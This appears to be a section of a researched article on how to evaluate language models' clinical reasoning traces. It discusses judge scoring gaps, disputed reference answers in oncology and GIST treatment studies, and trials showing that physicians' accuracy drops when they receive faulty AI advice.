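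The study's 8.8% rate of reasoning errors excludes incomplete work-ups, missed key findings and incorrect diagnoses, because other parts of the benchmark measured them. The share of traces with any serious fault is therefore much higher than 8.8%.

The judge did catch a missing result when a model openly guessed it. A 32-year-old woman had a lymphoma that needed intensive chemotherapy if two particular genes were rearranged. GPT-OSS 20B named the test that would show this but, without the result, assumed it was negative and chose the standard treatment. The judge classed this as a high-severity error.

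### True statements that don't settle the choice

A trace can also contain plenty of correct information that fits more than one recommendation. In another OncoRounds case, a 35-year-old man had acute myeloid leukaemia with an FLT3-ITD mutation. GLM 4.7 correctly identified the mutation as raising his risk, ruled out a drug whose target his cancer cells lacked, and noted that he was young enough for a transplant. It then recommended a standard treatment for newly diagnosed patients.

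His leukaemia had come back after earlier treatment, which usually calls for a different plan than new leukaemia does. Everything GLM 4.7 had established about the mutation and the transplant applied to both new and relapsed leukaemia, so none of it helped choose between the plans. The judge identified the missed relapse but still described the reasoning as outstanding and gave it at least 9 points.

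The same fault may explain part of MedR-Bench's treatment results, in which about 95% of the checked steps were factual but at most 31% of the plans were correct. For the woman with the swollen calf, a model might write that apixaban treats clots, comes as a tablet and needs no routine blood monitoring. All of that is true, but if her kidneys are failing, she may need a different drug. A rater can look for this fault by asking whether any statement in the trace would have been different if another treatment had been better. If not, the trace hasn't justified the recommendation.

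### An error in the last inference

Averaging the scores of a trace's steps can hide a single error, even when that error is the recommendation. Suppose a trace about the woman with the swollen calf has eight steps. The first five cover everything in the expert's reference: the signs of a clot, the case against pneumonia, the limits of the D-dimer test, the need for an electrocardiogram, and an early blood thinner. The next two correctly explain that a CT scan would settle the question and that contrast dye can harm weak kidneys. The last step gives the wrong recommendation: "She should therefore go home, have her kidneys checked next week and come back for the scan."

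The patient could die if a doctor followed the recommendation, but the trace still scores well. All eight steps bear on the decision, so efficiency is 100%. Completeness is also 100%, and factuality is 7 ÷ 8, or 88%. The trace would probably score 9 or 10 on R-IDEA, which awards points for the summary and the diagnoses but not for the plan.

Sometimes the error comes even later. In the vomiting baby case from Moëll and colleagues, the model reached one option in its trace but gave a different one as its answer.

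OncoRounds includes a milder example, a 70-year-old man with a dark brown lump on his ankle. Claude Opus 4.6 described the colour as unusual for Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer that often affects people with weak immune systems, and listed lymphoma as an alternative, but still diagnosed Kaposi sarcoma. The reference diagnosis was a blood cancer that had returned. The judge, another copy of Claude Opus 4.6, flagged the mistake and gave the trace low marks for its summary and its treatment of alternatives, so a judge can catch this kind of error even when the same model wrote the trace.

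An evaluator can score the last step separately so that an average doesn't hide it. The rater would read the rest of the trace, decide which recommendation it supports, and only then see the model's recommendation. In the swollen calf case, almost any doctor who read the first seven steps would expect an urgent scan, and would notice at once that the model had recommended something else.

### When the reference answer is open to dispute

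Some answers count as wrong only because they differ from the reference. For example, the researchers faulted Kimi K2 Thinking's diagnosis of the 71-year-old man for leaving out the chromosome changes, but also for suggesting that he might have inherited a mutation in the gene DDX41. The trace judge praised that same suggestion. It was reasonable, because the mutation appeared in 43% of the DNA copies tested and an inherited mutation usually appears in about half. An inherited mutation could also matter to his relatives.

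In another case, GPT-4.1 diagnosed relapsed leukaemia with ongoing sepsis and got half credit. The researchers explain the score by saying that sepsis wasn't part of the reference diagnosis, although their title for the case includes septic shock. GPT-4.1 also failed to mention the patient's transplant, but the researchers don't give that as a reason. They acknowledge that acceptable answers vary between hospitals and that treatment differs between the United States and Europe.

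In *Evaluating reasoning models for therapy recommendations in gastrointestinal stromal tumors*, Harbrücker, Menge and colleagues (2026) checked how often a different answer was still defensible. They used 65 real cases of this rare digestive-tract cancer from a hospital in Mannheim. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 received each patient's details and the German treatment guideline, simulated a discussion among specialists, and recommended a treatment. Five clinicians rated how closely each recommendation matched the decision of the hospital's tumour board, a meeting of specialists who agree on a plan. They did not rate the traces.

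For recommendations that differed from the board's decision, two surgeons then checked whether they followed the guideline.

| | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly or completely matched the board | 50 of 65 (77%) | 35 of 65 (54%) |
| Differed from the board | 15 | 30 |
| Differed, and the guideline covered the question | 13 | 30 |
| Differed, but fully followed the guideline | 2 | 6 |
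| Matched the board or the guideline | 52 of 65 (80%) | 41 of 65 (63%) |

Of the 43 differing recommendations that the surgeons could check, eight (19%) fully followed the guideline. Disputed references therefore explain some of the apparent errors in this study, but probably not most of them. In one response, DeepSeek-R1 cited two sections of the guideline to support drug treatment before surgery for a bleeding tumour, but neither section recommends it.

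The surgeons also rated how well the models understood the cases. When a model's recommendation differed from the board's, the median rating was 5 out of 5 for o1 and 4.25 for DeepSeek-R1. These ratings show that clinicians can be satisfied with a model's grasp of the patient and still disagree with its plan, although understanding a case isn't the same as reasoning well about it.

The 19% figure could underestimate the share of defensible answers. A plan can depart from a guideline for a good reason, such as a patient's other illnesses. Harbrücker and colleagues also checked only the models' recommendations against the guideline. They did not check the board's decisions, so the board could have departed from the guideline in some of the disagreements. They cite an earlier trial in which the boards of certified sarcoma centres, given the same cases, varied significantly in their decisions.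 Another centre's board might have agreed with some of the rejected plans.

The five raters agreed closely (ICC 0.93) on whether a plan matched the board's, but that doesn't mean the board was right. The board's records averaged only 79 characters, so a reader couldn't easily work out why it had chosen a plan.

Before concluding that a model reasoned well but answered wrong, an evaluator should have clinicians compare the model's recommendation with the reference answer without knowing which is which. In the table of 100 cases, ten have sound reasoning and a wrong answer. Suppose the clinicians judge two of those ten answers to be acceptable alternatives. The model's overall accuracy would rise from 80% to 82%, and its accuracy in the 70 cases with sound reasoning would rise from 86% (60 cases) to 89% (62 cases). The other eight cases would still have sound reasoning and a wrong answer.

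### What wrong advice does to physicians

A wrong answer does the most harm when a physician accepts it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues measured this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the randomised trial of 44 physicians mentioned earlier, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The physicians had 75 minutes for the six cases and could use their usual resources as well as ChatGPT-4o's recommendations.

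The group with faulty advice received advice containing deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians scored each participant's alternatives, evidence and proposed next steps without knowing which group the participant was in.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
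| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

Only half of the second group's cases contained errors, so the averages probably understate the effect of each error. If these physicians did as well as the others on the three unaltered cases, their average reasoning score on the three altered ones was about 62%.

The advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted it.

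The trial had no group without AI advice, so it doesn't show that physicians with faulty advice did worse than they would have done alone. The difference between the groups combines the harm from wrong recommendations with the loss of the help that correct ones would have given.

In their trial, Qazi and colleagues varied whether the advice was correct, but not whether the physicians saw reasoning with it or how good that reasoning was. A well-written trace could have made the errors more convincing or helped the physicians find them.

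Research on other kinds of explanation gives some reason to worry. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

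*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) provides more direct evidence on traces. Physicians judged the reasoning that models displayed as well as their final outputs. In the 50 cases where they rejected the reasoning of a tool-using version of o3 as circular or invented, they ranked its output first only once. In the 265 cases where they preferred its reasoning, they ranked its output first 58% of the time. The same physicians judged the reasoning and the outputs, so a poor output may sometimes have made the reasoning look worse.

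Physicians often misjudged which outputs to trust. For a reasoning model without tools, the published counts suggest that they trusted about 245 outputs, of which 67 (27%) were wrong. They distrusted about 70, of which 37 (53%) were right. They made both kinds of mistake less often with the tool-using system.
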